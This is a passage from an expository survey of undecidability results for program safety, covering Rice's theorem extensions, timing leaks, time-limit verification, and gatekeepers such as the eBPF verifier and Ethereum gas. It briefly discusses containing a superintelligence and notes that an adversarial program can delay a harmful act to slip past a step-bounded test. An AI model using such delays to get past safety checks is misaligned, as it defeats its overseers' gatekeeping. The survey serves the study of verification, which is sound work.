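These theorems are about the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises in programs not designed to cause it. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed those that had not performed the forbidden operation by then.

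About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. A 32-step test missed only 0.2% of the longest unsafe programs. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

The Goldbach program, by contrast, passed at every limit up to a million steps, by which point it had checked all the even numbers up to about two million. As a control, Pérez-Acle built a similar program around the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

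For confidentiality, raising the test's limit from 64 steps to 4,096 did not reduce the share of compliant programs it wrongly rejected, which stayed between 0.03% and 0.37%, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps, more than 5,400 at each limit. Every one publishes the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so wherever the test stops, one run is ahead of the other and the program seems to leak.

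Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That seems right for random code, but random code is not much like the software that people or AI systems write, and he notes that another distribution would give different rates. The error counts also exclude programs whose true status his methods couldn't settle, and these probably include the hard cases. The figures also don't offer reassurance about an author who wants to get past the test, since a single loop can delay a harmful act by a few thousand steps.

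### Widening the function instead

Another way to bring acts under Rice's theorem is to widen the function to include them, and then cite the original theorem. McCann does this with pairs of an output and an effect trace, and Majumdar with histories of interaction. Endless runs are a good test of both proposals because the proof of Rice's theorem needs a program that never halts, and many real programs, such as web servers, are meant to run indefinitely.

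McCann's proposal fails the test as it stands. A run that never halts produces no pair, so a program that overwrites the disk and then loops forever computes the same function, in McCann's sense, as one that only loops. The first program violates a ban on overwriting the disk and the second complies, so compliance is not extensional, contrary to McCann's claim. Applying the policy only to runs that halt would rescue the claim, but it would also exempt the first program.

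A better repair is to let the function take a position as well as an input, so that F(*x*, *n*) is the *n*th action the program performs on input *x*, and is undefined if the program performs fewer than *n* actions. Each value of F is then finite even when the run is endless, and whether a program ever overwrites the disk depends only on F.

With this change Rice's original theorem is enough. Any program *e* that computes a function of *x* and *n* can be translated into one that computes *e*'s value at (*x*, 1), performs the action it stands for, then does the same for (*x*, 2), and so on. If a value doesn't stand for any action, the translation loops silently. Two programs that compute the same function have translations with the same trace, so whether the translation of *e* breaks the policy is an extensional question about *e*. It is also non-trivial, because every possible trace function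 arises from some *e*. By Rice's theorem the question is undecidable. An algorithm that decided whether programs break the policy would answer it, so no such algorithm exists. McCann's conclusion therefore holds for policies on traces, even though it doesn't follow from the pairs.

Majumdar's histories alternate between what an agent observes and what it does. Two agents are equivalent if, under the same resource budget, they produce the same histories with the same probabilities on every task. A lemma shows that if one of two equivalent agents is an artificial general intelligence by Majumdar's definition, so is the other, because an agent's score on a task depends only on the probabilities of its histories. Histories can be infinite, and a score can depend on the whole of an infinite history, so an agent that acts forever does not raise the kind of difficulty that McCann's pairs have.

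In Majumdar's model, an agent must choose an action after every observation and stay within fixed limits on computation and time. A program that computes forever before its first action meets neither requirement, so the never-halting program in the proof of Rice's theorem is not an agent. A program that simulates an arbitrary machine and then behaves like a qualifying agent may not be one either, since the simulation can exceed any fixed limit. Restricting the class of programs to agents therefore excludes those the proof relies on.

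The property is even decidable for some choices of tasks. Given a finite list of short tasks with known odds, one could compute the agent's exact score by following every branch of each interaction within the budget. The result would hold if Majumdar dropped the budgets and let a history stop when the agent stops responding. One could then simulate a machine between the first observation and the first action, and the history would not show the delay.

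### Time and internal steps

All these models leave out delay. Pérez-Acle states that the observer sees neither the program's internal steps nor the clock, and can't tell a program that has stopped without answering from one that is still running. Amer and colleagues' traces record the order of actions but not when they happen, so a controller that steers Fox's bus away from the cliff in half a second has the same trace as one that issues the same command a year later. The traces also leave out the work tape, so a program that writes a secret there and erases it has the same trace as one that never wrote it.

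Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule has the same gap. Suppose a program publishes an identical report for both values of the secret but takes a second longer when the secret is 1. The program satisfies the rule, but anyone who times it can learn the secret.

Adding the clock to the trace would not extend the theorem to these harms. If every step of computation added a tick to the trace, no program could wait without adding to its trace, and the proof would fail at its first step. The theorem would also be false, because "overwrites the disk within ten ticks on input 0" would be a behavioral policy that forbids some programs and permits others, yet is decidable.

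## The view that undecidability also reaches how a function is computed

A program can return the right answer, perform no forbidden act and still do harm through the way it computes. For example, it may use far too much electricity or give its answer too late. Since 2008, computer scientists have proved several "intensional" versions of Rice's theorem, which are about how programs compute.

These theorems can't cover every question about the resources a program uses, because a question about its exact number of steps may be decidable. The versions for time and memory avoid this problem by comparing only how fast a program's use of them grows as its input gets longer. They treat two programs as equivalent even if one always takes twice as long as the other.

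### Measuring the cost of a run

In 1967 Manuel Blum proposed two axioms that any measure of a program's cost should satisfy. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, write Φₐ(*x*) for the cost of running program *a* on input *x*. The axioms are then:

1. Φₐ(*x*) has a value exactly when *a* halts on *x*.
2. An algorithm can determine, for any *a*, *x* and *m*, whether Φₐ(*x*) equals *m*.

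The number of steps satisfies both. To check whether a run takes exactly *m* steps, we run the program for *m* steps and see whether it halts on the last one.

The number of tape cells a machine uses also satisfies them, as long as we leave it undefined for runs that never end. While a machine stays within *m* cells, it has only finitely many combinations of state, head position and tape contents. If we run it for long enough, it must halt, leave those cells or repeat a combination, and a machine that repeats a combination never halts.

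We can treat electricity the same way in a simplified model where each instruction uses a fixed, positive whole number of units of energy. The total is defined exactly when the program halts, and we can check whether it equals *m* by running the program until it either halts or uses more than *m* units. The total is also within a constant factor of the number of steps, because the energy used by each instruction lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

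The program's answer is not a complexity measure. It satisfies the first axiom, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a program returns *m* on *x*, because the program might never halt.

### Programs with the same function and similar cost

Asperti (2008), in *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem*, uses Blum's measures to group programs more finely than Rice did. Two programs *a* and *b* are *similar* if they compute the same function and their costs differ by at most a constant factor. More precisely, there must be positive constants *c* and *C* such that

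*c* · Φ_b(*x*) ≤ Φₐ(*x*) ≤ *C* · Φ_b(*x*)

for all but finitely many of the inputs *x* on which the programs halt.

Pavlovic's four doubling programs fall into two groups if we count arithmetic operations. The program that adds is similar to the one that multiplies, and the two search programs are similar to each other. But neither search program is similar to the one that adds, because the ratio between their operation counts grows without limit as *m* increases.

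A *complexity clique* is a set of programs that contains every program similar to any of its members. This gives a weaker swap test, in which we may replace a program only with one that computes the same function with similar complexity. Every extensional property passes, since no swap that preserves the function affects it. "Runs in polynomial time" also passes. It means that the program halts on every input and its running time stays below some polynomial in the input's length, such as *n*² + 10. "Halts within 1,000 steps on input 0" fails, because adding a few steps to a program can push it past the limit.

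Cliques differ from the usual complexity classes. Baldan and colleagues point out that complexity classes are sets of functions, so they correspond to extensional properties of programs. For example, "computes a function that some program can compute in polynomial time" is extensional, and Rice's theorem covers it. A sorting program that takes exponential time still has this property, because other programs sort in polynomial time. But to assess harm, we need to know about the program that is actually running.

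### Why only trivial cliques are decidable

Asperti proved that every decidable complexity clique is trivial, meaning it contains either every program or none. Rice's theorem is a special case, since every extensional set is a complexity clique.

The proof reuses the program *t* from the textbook proof of Rice's theorem. On input *j*, *t* runs an arbitrary program *a* on a fixed input *i* and then runs *b* on *j*. Suppose an algorithm decides a non-trivial clique. We can again assume that the never-halting program *loop* is outside the clique, since the programs outside a clique also form a clique. We then choose *b* from inside the clique.

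If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* computes the same function as *b*. The extra work may be enormous, but it is the same for every *j*, because *a* always runs on *i*. Call the extra number of steps *q*. Since *b* takes at least one step on any input,

Φ_b(*j*) ≤ Φₜ(*j*) = Φ_b(*j*) + *q* ≤ (*q* + 1) · Φ_b(*j*).

The complexities of *t* and *b* therefore differ by at most the constant factor *q* + 1, so *t* is similar to *b* and belongs to the clique.

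If *a* doesn't halt on *i*, then *t* doesn't halt on any input. It is then similar to *loop*, because both compute the function that is undefined everywhere and neither has halting runs whose complexity could differ. So *t*, like *loop*, is outside the clique, and an algorithm that decided membership in the clique would solve the halting problem.

It doesn't matter in Rice's theorem if *a* takes a year to halt, because the property concerns only the function, and it doesn't matter here because a year is a constant.

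Blum's axioms aren't enough for this argument, because they allow odd measures on which running two programs in a row uses far more of a resource than running them separately. The proof also requires resource use to combine as it does on ordinary machines, where running both programs takes about the sum of the two amounts or, for memory, about the larger one, since the second program can reuse the first one's space.

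### Confirming that a program is fast

The set of programs that run in polynomial time is a non-trivial clique, so it is undecidable. Asperti also showed that it isn't semi-decidable, so any method that confirms every program in the set also confirms at least one program outside it.

We can prove this directly. For any program *a* and input *i*, write a program *u* that does the following on an input of length *n*:

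1. Run *a* on *i* for *n* steps.
2. If *a* has not halted, return 0.
3. If *a* has halted, count to 2ⁿ and then return 0.

If *a* never halts on *i*, then *u* never reaches the long count and runs in polynomial time. If *a* halts after *k* steps, then *u* takes exponential time on every input of length *k* or more. A method that could confirm polynomial running time would therefore confirm that *a* never halts. Running that method alongside *a* would solve the halting problem.

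Confirming that a program is slow is no easier. Suppose we change *u* so that it does the long count when *a* has *not* halted and returns 0 immediately when it has. The new program runs in polynomial time if *a* halts, because only finitely many inputs are slow, and in exponential time if *a* never halts. So no general method can confirm either answer, although people can still prove either one for particular programs.

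Asperti derived the result from the more general result that a semi-decidable clique must be extensional. Running in polynomial time is not extensional, because enough padding can make a program exceed polynomial time without changing the function it computes.

The general result requires costs that grow without limit as inputs get longer. Without this requirement there are exceptions, such as the property that a Turing machine halts within some fixed number of steps on every input. Padding can change whether a machine has this property, but the property is semi-decidable. We can try each limit *c* in turn and run the machine for *c* steps on every input of up to *c* symbols. Longer inputs don't need checking because the machine can't read past the first *c* symbols in *c* steps.

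The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes which extensional properties we can confirm. Roughly, a finite part of the function's table must be enough to establish the property, as with "returns 0 on input 5". Pérez-Acle presents his theorem about finite patterns of visible events as a transfer of Rice–Shapiro to observable behaviour. Asymptotic cost differs from visible events here because, if costs grow with the input, adding asymptotic cost to the function gives a checker nothing more to confirm.

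### Other ways of grouping programs

Moyen and Simonsen (2017), in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations*, treat both Rice's theorem and Asperti's as statements about equivalence relations. An equivalence relation sorts each program into exactly one group. Rice's relation groups programs that compute the same function, and Asperti's splits each of those groups by computational complexity. Both theorems then have the same form: no algorithm can decide whether a program belongs to a chosen set of one or more groups, unless that set includes every group.

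Some properties of programs must be undecidable, because there are uncountably many properties and only countably many algorithms. But this counting argument doesn't show which properties are undecidable, and some are easy to decide. For example, an algorithm can easily check whether a machine has a given number of states.

In 2019 Moyen and Simonsen proved a general theorem about which groupings of programs cause difficulty. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) restate a simplified version in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*. In that version, a grouping causes difficulty if, for any two programs *a* and *b* in different groups, there is a computable translation σ from programs to programs such that no decidable set contains every program that σ sends into *a*'s group and excludes every program that σ sends into *b*'s group. Moyen and Simonsen call a family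 of such translations an intricated switching family.

One such translation turns a program *x* into a program that does the following:

1. Run *x* on input 0.
2. If the result is 0, behave like *a*.
3. If the result is 1, behave like *b*.
4. If the result is anything else, loop forever.

This works when neither *a* nor *b* belongs to the never-halting group and the first step doesn't affect which group the new program belongs to. (If one of them belongs to that group, a reduction from the halting problem is enough.) We then have to show that no decidable set S contains every program that returns 0 on input 0 but no program that returns 1 on that input.

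Suppose S existed. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, we can write a program that has access to its own text. Let *d* be such a program, which checks whether it is in S and returns 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. If *d* is in S, it returns 1, so it should have been left out. If *d* is not in S, it returns 0, so it should have been included. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so S does not exist.

Suppose a decidable property holds for everything in *a*'s group and nothing in *b*'s. We could then test whether any program *x* belongs to a set like S by translating *x* and checking whether the result has the property. Since S can't exist, the property can't be decidable.

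This theorem also covers properties that don't respect the grouping. A property only has to include one whole group and exclude another, and it can split the remaining groups in any way. One example is "halts when given its own number as input." Two programs that compute the same function have different numbers, and the function may be defined at only one of them. Replacing one program with the other can therefore change whether the property holds, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. But the property holds for every program that always halts and for no program that never halts, so it is undecidable by Moyen and Simonsen's theorem.

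Baldan and colleagues also proved the converse. If every property that includes one whole group and leaves out another is undecidable, then a switching family exists, and the translation it requires can leave every program unchanged. So the condition nearly restates the theorem, and the difficult part is showing that a particular grouping satisfies it.

### Which descriptions of a run the theorem covers

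Baldan and colleagues do this for a large class of groupings. They begin with an *abstract semantics*, which assigns each program a function describing some aspect of what it does and includes a rule for when two descriptions count as equivalent. The description might be the program's result, its running time, or both. For running time, the rule might be that two descriptions are equivalent if they grow at the same rate.

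Their theorem is that a property is undecidable if it includes every program in one group with equivalent descriptions and none in another, provided that the semantics meets two conditions. One is the *strong smn property*. For any program *b* with an input *x*, and any program *a* that needs several inputs, it must be possible to write a program that computes *b*'s answer on *x* and then runs *a* with that answer as its first input. The new program's description must be equivalent to *a*'s description with the answer already filled in. Asymptotic running time usually satisfies this because computing *b*'s answer on *x* adds only a fixed number of steps.

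The semantics must also have a *fair universal program*, an interpreter that can run any other program while keeping the description equivalent. For running time, the interpreter may slow each program down by a constant factor, which may differ between programs.

Whether a fair interpreter exists can depend on the type of machine. On a single-tape Turing machine, the interpreter can carry the simulated program's table along with the head, so the slowdown depends on the size of the table but not on the input. Baldan and colleagues treat the existence of such an interpreter as common knowledge but have no proper reference for it. They also report that machines with several tapes seem not to have one. The direct proof of Asperti's theorem doesn't need a universal interpreter, because it builds *a* into *t*.

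The proof of their theorem uses a generalised version of Kleene's result about programs that can use their own text. It says that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program has a description equivalent to that of its transformed version. If a decidable property included the whole group of a program *x*₁ and left out the whole group of another program *x*₀, a computable transformation could turn every program with the property into *x*₀ and every other program into *x*₁. Some program *a* would then be equivalent to its transformed version. If *a* has the property, it is equivalent to *x*₀ and so lacks it. If *a* lacks the property, it is equivalent to *x*₁ and so has it. Both cases are contradictory, so no such decidable property exists.

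The generalised result also implies that no tool can change how fast the running time grows for every program. At least one program's running time will still grow at the same rate, even if the tool is allowed to change what programs compute.

Sorting gives a simple example of the main theorem. In the worst case, insertion sort takes time proportional to *n*² to sort *n* items, while merge sort takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. For a million items, *n*² is about 50,000 times larger than *n* log *n* (with base-2 logarithms), so the choice between them can make a big difference to an electricity bill. The property "sorts correctly in time proportional to *n* log *n*" holds for every program similar to merge sort and for no program similar to insertion sort, so it is undecidable, even though merge sort and insertion sort compute the same function.

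The disk-overwriting program also fits the framework. A run's description is the number 1 if the run overwrites the disk, and undefined otherwise. Removing *b*'s instructions to overwrite the disk makes it possible to compute *b*'s answer without affecting the description. The removal can't change the answer because a program can never read the effect back. An interpreter can overwrite the disk whenever the program it is running would. Both conditions hold, so "overwrites the disk on some input" is undecidable. This also follows from the theorem that Amer and colleagues proved for traces.

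Baldan and colleagues give the number of different variables accessed during a run as an example of a description that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The strong smn property requires some program to have a description equivalent to one that is undefined everywhere, but this number has a value even for a run that never ends. Preparing an input may also access additional variables, so the isolation premise can fail here too. Questions about variable access may still be undecidable, but this theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

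### Values inside a running program

The same line of work also covers the values that a program's variables take while it runs. Baldan and colleagues study programs in a very limited language. A program can set a variable to 0 or copy one variable to another, with or without adding one. It can also test whether a variable equals another variable or a fixed number. At some points it may take any of several paths, and the analysis considers all of them.

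The language has no instruction for testing whether two variables differ, but a program can do this by starting a new variable *z* at either *x* + 1 or *y* + 1 and adding one to it any number of times. If *x* is smaller than *y*, a *z* that starts at *x* + 1 can reach *y*, and the same holds with *x* and *y* swapped. If *x* and *y* are equal, *z* starts above both and can never equal either. Some path therefore passes the test exactly when *x* and *y* differ. With this trick, the language can compute anything that a Turing machine can.

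It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every program in this language, whether a given non-trivial condition on the variables holds at a chosen point. For example, no algorithm can always determine whether a variable might be zero just before the program divides by it. Nor can an algorithm always determine whether the program ever reaches a certain point, which was the difficulty with the doubling program whose instruction to overwrite the disk never runs.

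Melo and colleagues used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI reaches a certain internal state. Their conclusion can hold for programs with unlimited memory, but it requires an argument about how the program runs, such as this one. It doesn't apply to a network with a fixed, finite number of possible states, because one could in principle follow the network until it repeated a state.

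### Programs that a cautious checker must reject

A checker can still be useful if it never approves a bad program but sometimes rejects a good one. Computer scientists call such a checker *sound*. Baldan and colleagues used their theorem to work out which good programs a sound checker must reject.

Their example is a checker that approves a program only if its running time grows at least as fast as *n*³. The checker always gives an answer, so the programs it rejects form a decidable set. This set includes every constant-time program, since none of them meets the requirement. By the theorem, a decidable set that includes one whole group can't leave out another whole group. The checker must therefore reject at least one program from every group, including groups whose programs take exponential time and so easily meet the requirement.

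Someone worried about waste would want the opposite checker, one that approves only programs whose running time grows no faster than *n*². This checker must reject every program that takes exponential time, so by the same argument it must also reject some programs that take only linear time.

The checker must reject infinitely many programs from each group. If it rejected only finitely many from some group, we could list those programs as exceptions and get a checker that rejected none from that group, which the theorem rules out.

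Pérez-Acle showed that any checkable set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe one. For asymptotic resource use, these failures occur at every growth rate, so a rejection alone doesn't show how fast a program's resource use grows. But the theorem doesn't imply that the checker must reject *every* program at a given rate, so a programmer whose efficient program is rejected may be able to write another that does the same job with similar resource use and passes.

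### A secret that affects the running time

Programs can also leak information through their running time. Suppose a program receives a public number and a secret bit, and an observer can count its steps. We want to know whether the number of steps ever depends on the secret.

For each Turing machine *e*, we can write a program Tₑ that makes this question as hard as the halting problem. Its input is a public number *n*, written as *n* tally marks, followed by a secret bit that is either 0 or 1. Tₑ does the following:

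1. Write *e*'s own code on a separate tape.
2. Move along the tally marks one at a time, and simulate one step of *e* on its own code for each mark. If *e* halts early, keep moving along the marks without simulating anything.
3. Read the secret bit. If *e* has halted and the bit is 1, take one extra step.
4. Return 0.

Suppose *e* halts on its own code after exactly 1,000 steps. If *n* is 999 or less, Tₑ takes the same time for both values of the secret bit. If *n* is 1,000 or more, Tₑ takes one step longer when the bit is 1, so an observer who knows *n* can work out the bit by counting steps. If *e* never halts on its own code, the bit never affects the running time.

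The timing of Tₑ therefore depends on the secret if and only if *e* halts on its own code. An algorithm that could decide whether timing depends on a secret would also decide which machines halt on their own code, and no algorithm can do that.

Rice's theorem can't give this result, because the programs Tₑ all compute the same function. Each halts on every input and returns 0, so any extensional property holds for all of them or none. Asperti's theorem can't give it either, because the programs also have similar running times. Writing *e*'s code takes a fixed number of steps, so Tₑ runs in *n* + *c*ₑ or *n* + *c*ₑ + 1 steps, where *c*ₑ is a constant we can compute from *e*. The programs are therefore all similar, and any complexity clique contains all of them or none.

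We know that these programs halt, what they return, and how long they take to within a single step, but whether they take that last step is undecidable. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the delay. A one-second pause in place of the extra step would make the leak much easier to observe, and researchers have measured timing leaks in real systems.

A leak of this kind can be confirmed. Since Tₑ always halts, we can try each value of *n* in turn, run the program with both values of the bit, and compare the number of steps. This search will eventually find a leak if there is one, but will never end if there isn't. Violations of Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule can't always be confirmed this way, because one of the two runs might go on forever.

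### What asymptotic cost leaves out

Asperti's theorem has no consequences for exact running times, because it treats programs as similar when their resource use differs by a constant factor. A program that waits a year before every answer is similar to one that answers immediately, since the delay is the same for every input. The definition also allows finitely many exceptions, so a program that uses a harmful amount of energy on one input can still be similar to a program that never does.

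Some questions about exact running times are decidable, such as whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps (five, in Keller's example). But it can be undecidable whether a program's running time matches a formula on every input. This is the case for whether Tₑ always takes exactly *n* + *c*ₑ steps, since it does so only if *e* never halts on its own code.

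## The view that many harms of execution can be checked or ruled out by design

On this view, people can reliably check for many harms, even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will *ever* do something harmful. People often need to know only whether a program will do harm within a certain time, and they can also choose which programs to run and when to stop them.

### Fixed limits

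Running a program on a given input for a million steps in a sandbox, where it cannot cause damage, shows whether it halts and whether it tries to overwrite a disk in that time.

Whether a program stays within a fixed limit of N steps on every input is also decidable, because a machine can't read past the first N symbols in N steps. But the number of inputs to test grows very quickly with N. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) uses a limit of five steps as an example. With a two-symbol alphabet, that limit requires testing 63 inputs. A limit of 1,000 steps requires testing about 2 × 10³⁰¹, which is impractical.

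### Counting delay as harm

Suppose a service gives each program a budget of one million steps, and we call a run harmful if the program either overwrites the disk or exceeds the budget. To check a program on a given input, we run it in a sandbox for up to a million steps:

1. If it tries to overwrite the disk, the run is harmful.
2. If it is still running after a million steps, the run is harmful.
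3. If it halts in time without trying to overwrite the disk, the run is safe.

One of these always happens, so the combined property is decidable. A doubling program that returns its answer after 40 steps is safe, and one that overwrites the disk at step 30 is harmful. A program that would overwrite the disk at step five billion also counts as harmful because it exceeds the budget, so the check doesn't need to detect the overwrite. Pérez-Acle's program, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, is still searching after a million steps, so it counts as harmful whether or not the conjecture is true.

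Whether a program ever overwrites the disk is undecidable on its own. The question becomes easier if failing to halt by a deadline also counts as harm, because any program still running at the deadline is then harmful regardless of what it does later.

The change also defeats the reduction that Alfonseca and colleagues used, which works only if running forever is harmless. Their program HaltHarm simulates a machine T and then hurts people if T halts. If exceeding the budget is also harmful, HaltHarm is harmful whether or not T halts, so a correct verdict on it doesn't show whether T halts.

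This result depends heavily on the definition of harm. A weather forecast that takes a billion steps isn't harmful in any ordinary sense, but it would fail this check. A step budget makes sense when a late answer does damage, as on Fox's bus, or when the operator would stop the program at that point anyway. Otherwise, the check replaces the question of whether a program is harmful with an easier one.

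### Limits that grow with the input

Most programs need more time for longer inputs, so a reasonable limit might be 100*n* + 1 steps on an input of length *n*. A machine *runs in time T(n)* if it takes at most T(*n*) steps on every input of length *n*. Gajser worked out which of these limits an algorithm can verify, and the answer depends on both T and the number of tapes the machine has.

For machines with several tapes, the question of whether a machine keeps to the time limit T(*n*) is undecidable exactly when T(*n*) is at least *n* + 1 for every *n*. If T(*n*) is less than *n* + 1 for even one *n*, a machine that keeps to the limit can't read past the first *n* symbols of any input, so a finite check is enough. Oddly, this makes the question decidable for the limit *n*³. That limit allows zero steps on the empty input, and every machine takes at least one, so the answer is always no.

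The proof of the undecidable case turns any machine H into a new machine that uses its input tape as a clock. On an input of length *n*, the new machine simulates H on a second, blank tape, moving one cell along the input with each step. If H has halted by the end of the input, the new machine loops forever; otherwise it halts after exactly *n* + 1 steps. It therefore keeps to the limit on every input if and only if H never halts. A more generous limit doesn't change this, because the new machine either takes *n* + 1 steps or never stops.

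A one-tape machine has to keep the clock and the simulation on the same tape. In Gajser's construction, the head sweeps back and forth across the input, and each sweep takes about *n* steps. Every sweep in which the clock advances erases all but a fixed fraction of the remaining clock marks, so the clock lasts for about log *n* sweeps. If the input is long enough, the simulation of any H that halts will finish in that time, but the sweeps take about *n* log *n* steps in total. The question is therefore undecidable for limits that are always at least *n* + 1 and grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*.

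Gajser proved that an algorithm can verify any limit T below that growth rate, provided T meets some conditions on how easily we can compute with it. Every linear limit C*n* + D with whole-number constants qualifies. For each boundary between neighbouring tape cells, Gajser records the machine's state each time the head crosses it. If a machine keeps to the limit, these records can't be longer than a bound we can compute in advance, so only finitely many different records are possible. On a long enough input, two boundaries must therefore have the same record, and removing the tape between them doesn't change what happens on the rest. All long inputs are therefore built from short pieces, and the algorithm can count the machine's steps on each piece and check whether any combination breaks the limit.

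| Does the machine halt on every input of length *n* within... | One tape | Several tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps? | Decidable | Decidable |
| 100*n* + 1 steps? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| *n*² + 10 steps? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| some constant number of steps? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The last row differs from the first because the constant isn't specified. For any machine H, we can write a program that simulates H for *n* steps on inputs of length *n*, stops early if H halts, and otherwise takes at least one extra step. Its running time stays below some constant if and only if H halts, so no algorithm can decide whether a program has such a limit. Gajser proves the same undecidability for any class of limits that includes arbitrarily large constants, such as the polynomials, which Asperti's theorem also covers.

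The decidable case for one tape is of limited use. A one-tape machine whose running time grows more slowly than *n* log *n* can recognise only what a device with a fixed amount of memory could recognise in a single pass over the input. It can't check whether a text reads the same backwards, for example. Verification can also take an extremely long time. Gajser's (2013) *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* describes a procedure for one-tape machines that may have several possible next steps. Even when allowed to make lucky guesses, the procedure takes time of order *q*¹⁰² to confirm that a machine with *q* states violates the limit 100*n* + 1. For 50 states, that is about 10¹⁷³ steps.

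Ordinary software resembles the machines with several tapes because a program can keep a counter in one part of memory while it works in another. Therefore, no algorithm can verify even a linear time limit for every program in an ordinary language with unlimited memory.

### Proving particular programs safe

People can still prove that one particular program keeps to its limit or never performs a forbidden act. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. They accept that no procedure can predict what every program will do, but argue that engineers are interested in particular programs. A program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can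 prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so proving it safe would mean proving all of those programs safe too. The CSER researchers reply that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. They add that even a very capable system would run programs for a reason, just as a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program but in practice carries out only useful ones.

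Restricting what the system can run is a good answer, but having a reason to run a program doesn't make it predictable. For example, it is sensible to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but no one knows whether an unbounded search would end. Pérez-Acle points out that language models with tool access already submit code for execution, so a gatekeeper may face programs that nobody chose in advance. The CSER researchers themselves warn that a system may be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

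Still, a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable set is enough if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden ones. The gatekeeper can then reject every program outside the set, even safe ones. This approach becomes less useful as it rejects more safe programs. Pérez-Acle counted them for very small machines, using a rule that admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

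### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux has a gatekeeper of this kind, called the verifier, in its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel lets users load small programs written for an instruction set called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in one of these programs could crash the whole computer, so the verifier checks each program before it runs. It is meant to ensure that the program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, releases any locks it takes, doesn't overflow its stack, and terminates (Jia, Qin and colleagues, *Rex*, 2025).

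The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could have, so it can cover many inputs at once. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, it explores at most one million instructions and rejects any program that needs more. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, reported that the verifier processes a million instructions in a tenth of a second on a typical machine.

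The verifier used to reject any program that contained a loop. Since Linux 5.3 it has accepted loops that it can follow to the end, but the instructions in every round count towards the limit of one million. In an example from eBPF Docs, a reference site for developers, a loop that runs up to 100 times and contains 20 instructions and a few branches uses up a few thousand instructions of that limit.

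This approach rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte block of memory. If the first record takes up *u* bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − *u* bytes, so together they always fit. But the verifier calculates the second record's starting position and its length separately, and each can be anywhere from 0 to 800. Adding the two ranges gives a possible end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

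Jia, Qin and colleagues found 72 code changes in which developers had reworked safe programs because the verifier rejected them. In 27 of these, the program had exceeded the verifier's limits, and the developers had to split it up or simplify it. One caching system needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to divide them into seven. Linux has since raised the limit.

The kernel can accept more safe programs if users supply a proof, which it only has to check. For the example with two records, a proof of 33 steps is enough. The kernel then depends on the proof checker being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker, some of which would let an attacker load an unsafe program with a forged proof. They wrote a replacement called Keel and proved that it never accepts a false proof.

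Cai and colleagues also proved that Keel's running time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. No algorithm can verify this for every program, but as in the CSER argument, they needed to prove it for only one program, which they designed to make the proof possible. Keel starts with time and memory counters proportional to the size of the input, and reduces them before each loop whose length depends on the input.

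The verifier itself has no such proof. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes a formal check of the whole verifier as an open research problem, made harder by frequent changes to its code. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues counted 22 verifier bugs that developers fixed in 2021 and 2022.

### From termination to deadlines

Even a perfect verifier would leave some harms unchecked, because eBPF programs can call kernel functions that the verifier doesn't analyse. Jia, Sahu and colleagues used such calls to write a program that passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds. They calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. That program would eventually terminate, but far too late for anyone waiting for the computer to respond. Raj's *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* (2025), a proposal to kernel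 developers, also notes that the verifier ensures that programs terminate but doesn't limit their total running time.

Where a late answer is dangerous, as in the controls of an aircraft or a car, engineers use worst-case execution time analysis, which calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take on a particular processor. The analysis requires a maximum number of iterations for every loop, which the programmer may have to supply. It also requires a model of the processor's timing, because the same instruction can take much longer when its data isn't in fast memory. If the model is right, a program that passes will always meet its deadline. But the analysis has to allow for combinations of delays that may never occur, so it can reject programs that would always finish in time.

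*Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF* proposes a similar approach for Linux, which combines code analysis with test runs to estimate the range of a program's running time before anyone installs it. The actual running times in the demonstrations fell within the estimated range, though this is weaker evidence than a proven upper limit.

### Stopping programs while they run

Another option is to run a program without predicting its running time, and stop it if it takes too long. Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, does this with a unit called gas. Every operation uses some gas, and the sender of a transaction sets a limit on how much it may use and pays for what it uses. If the gas runs out, Ethereum stops the program and cancels its changes to the shared ledger, but the sender still pays for the gas.

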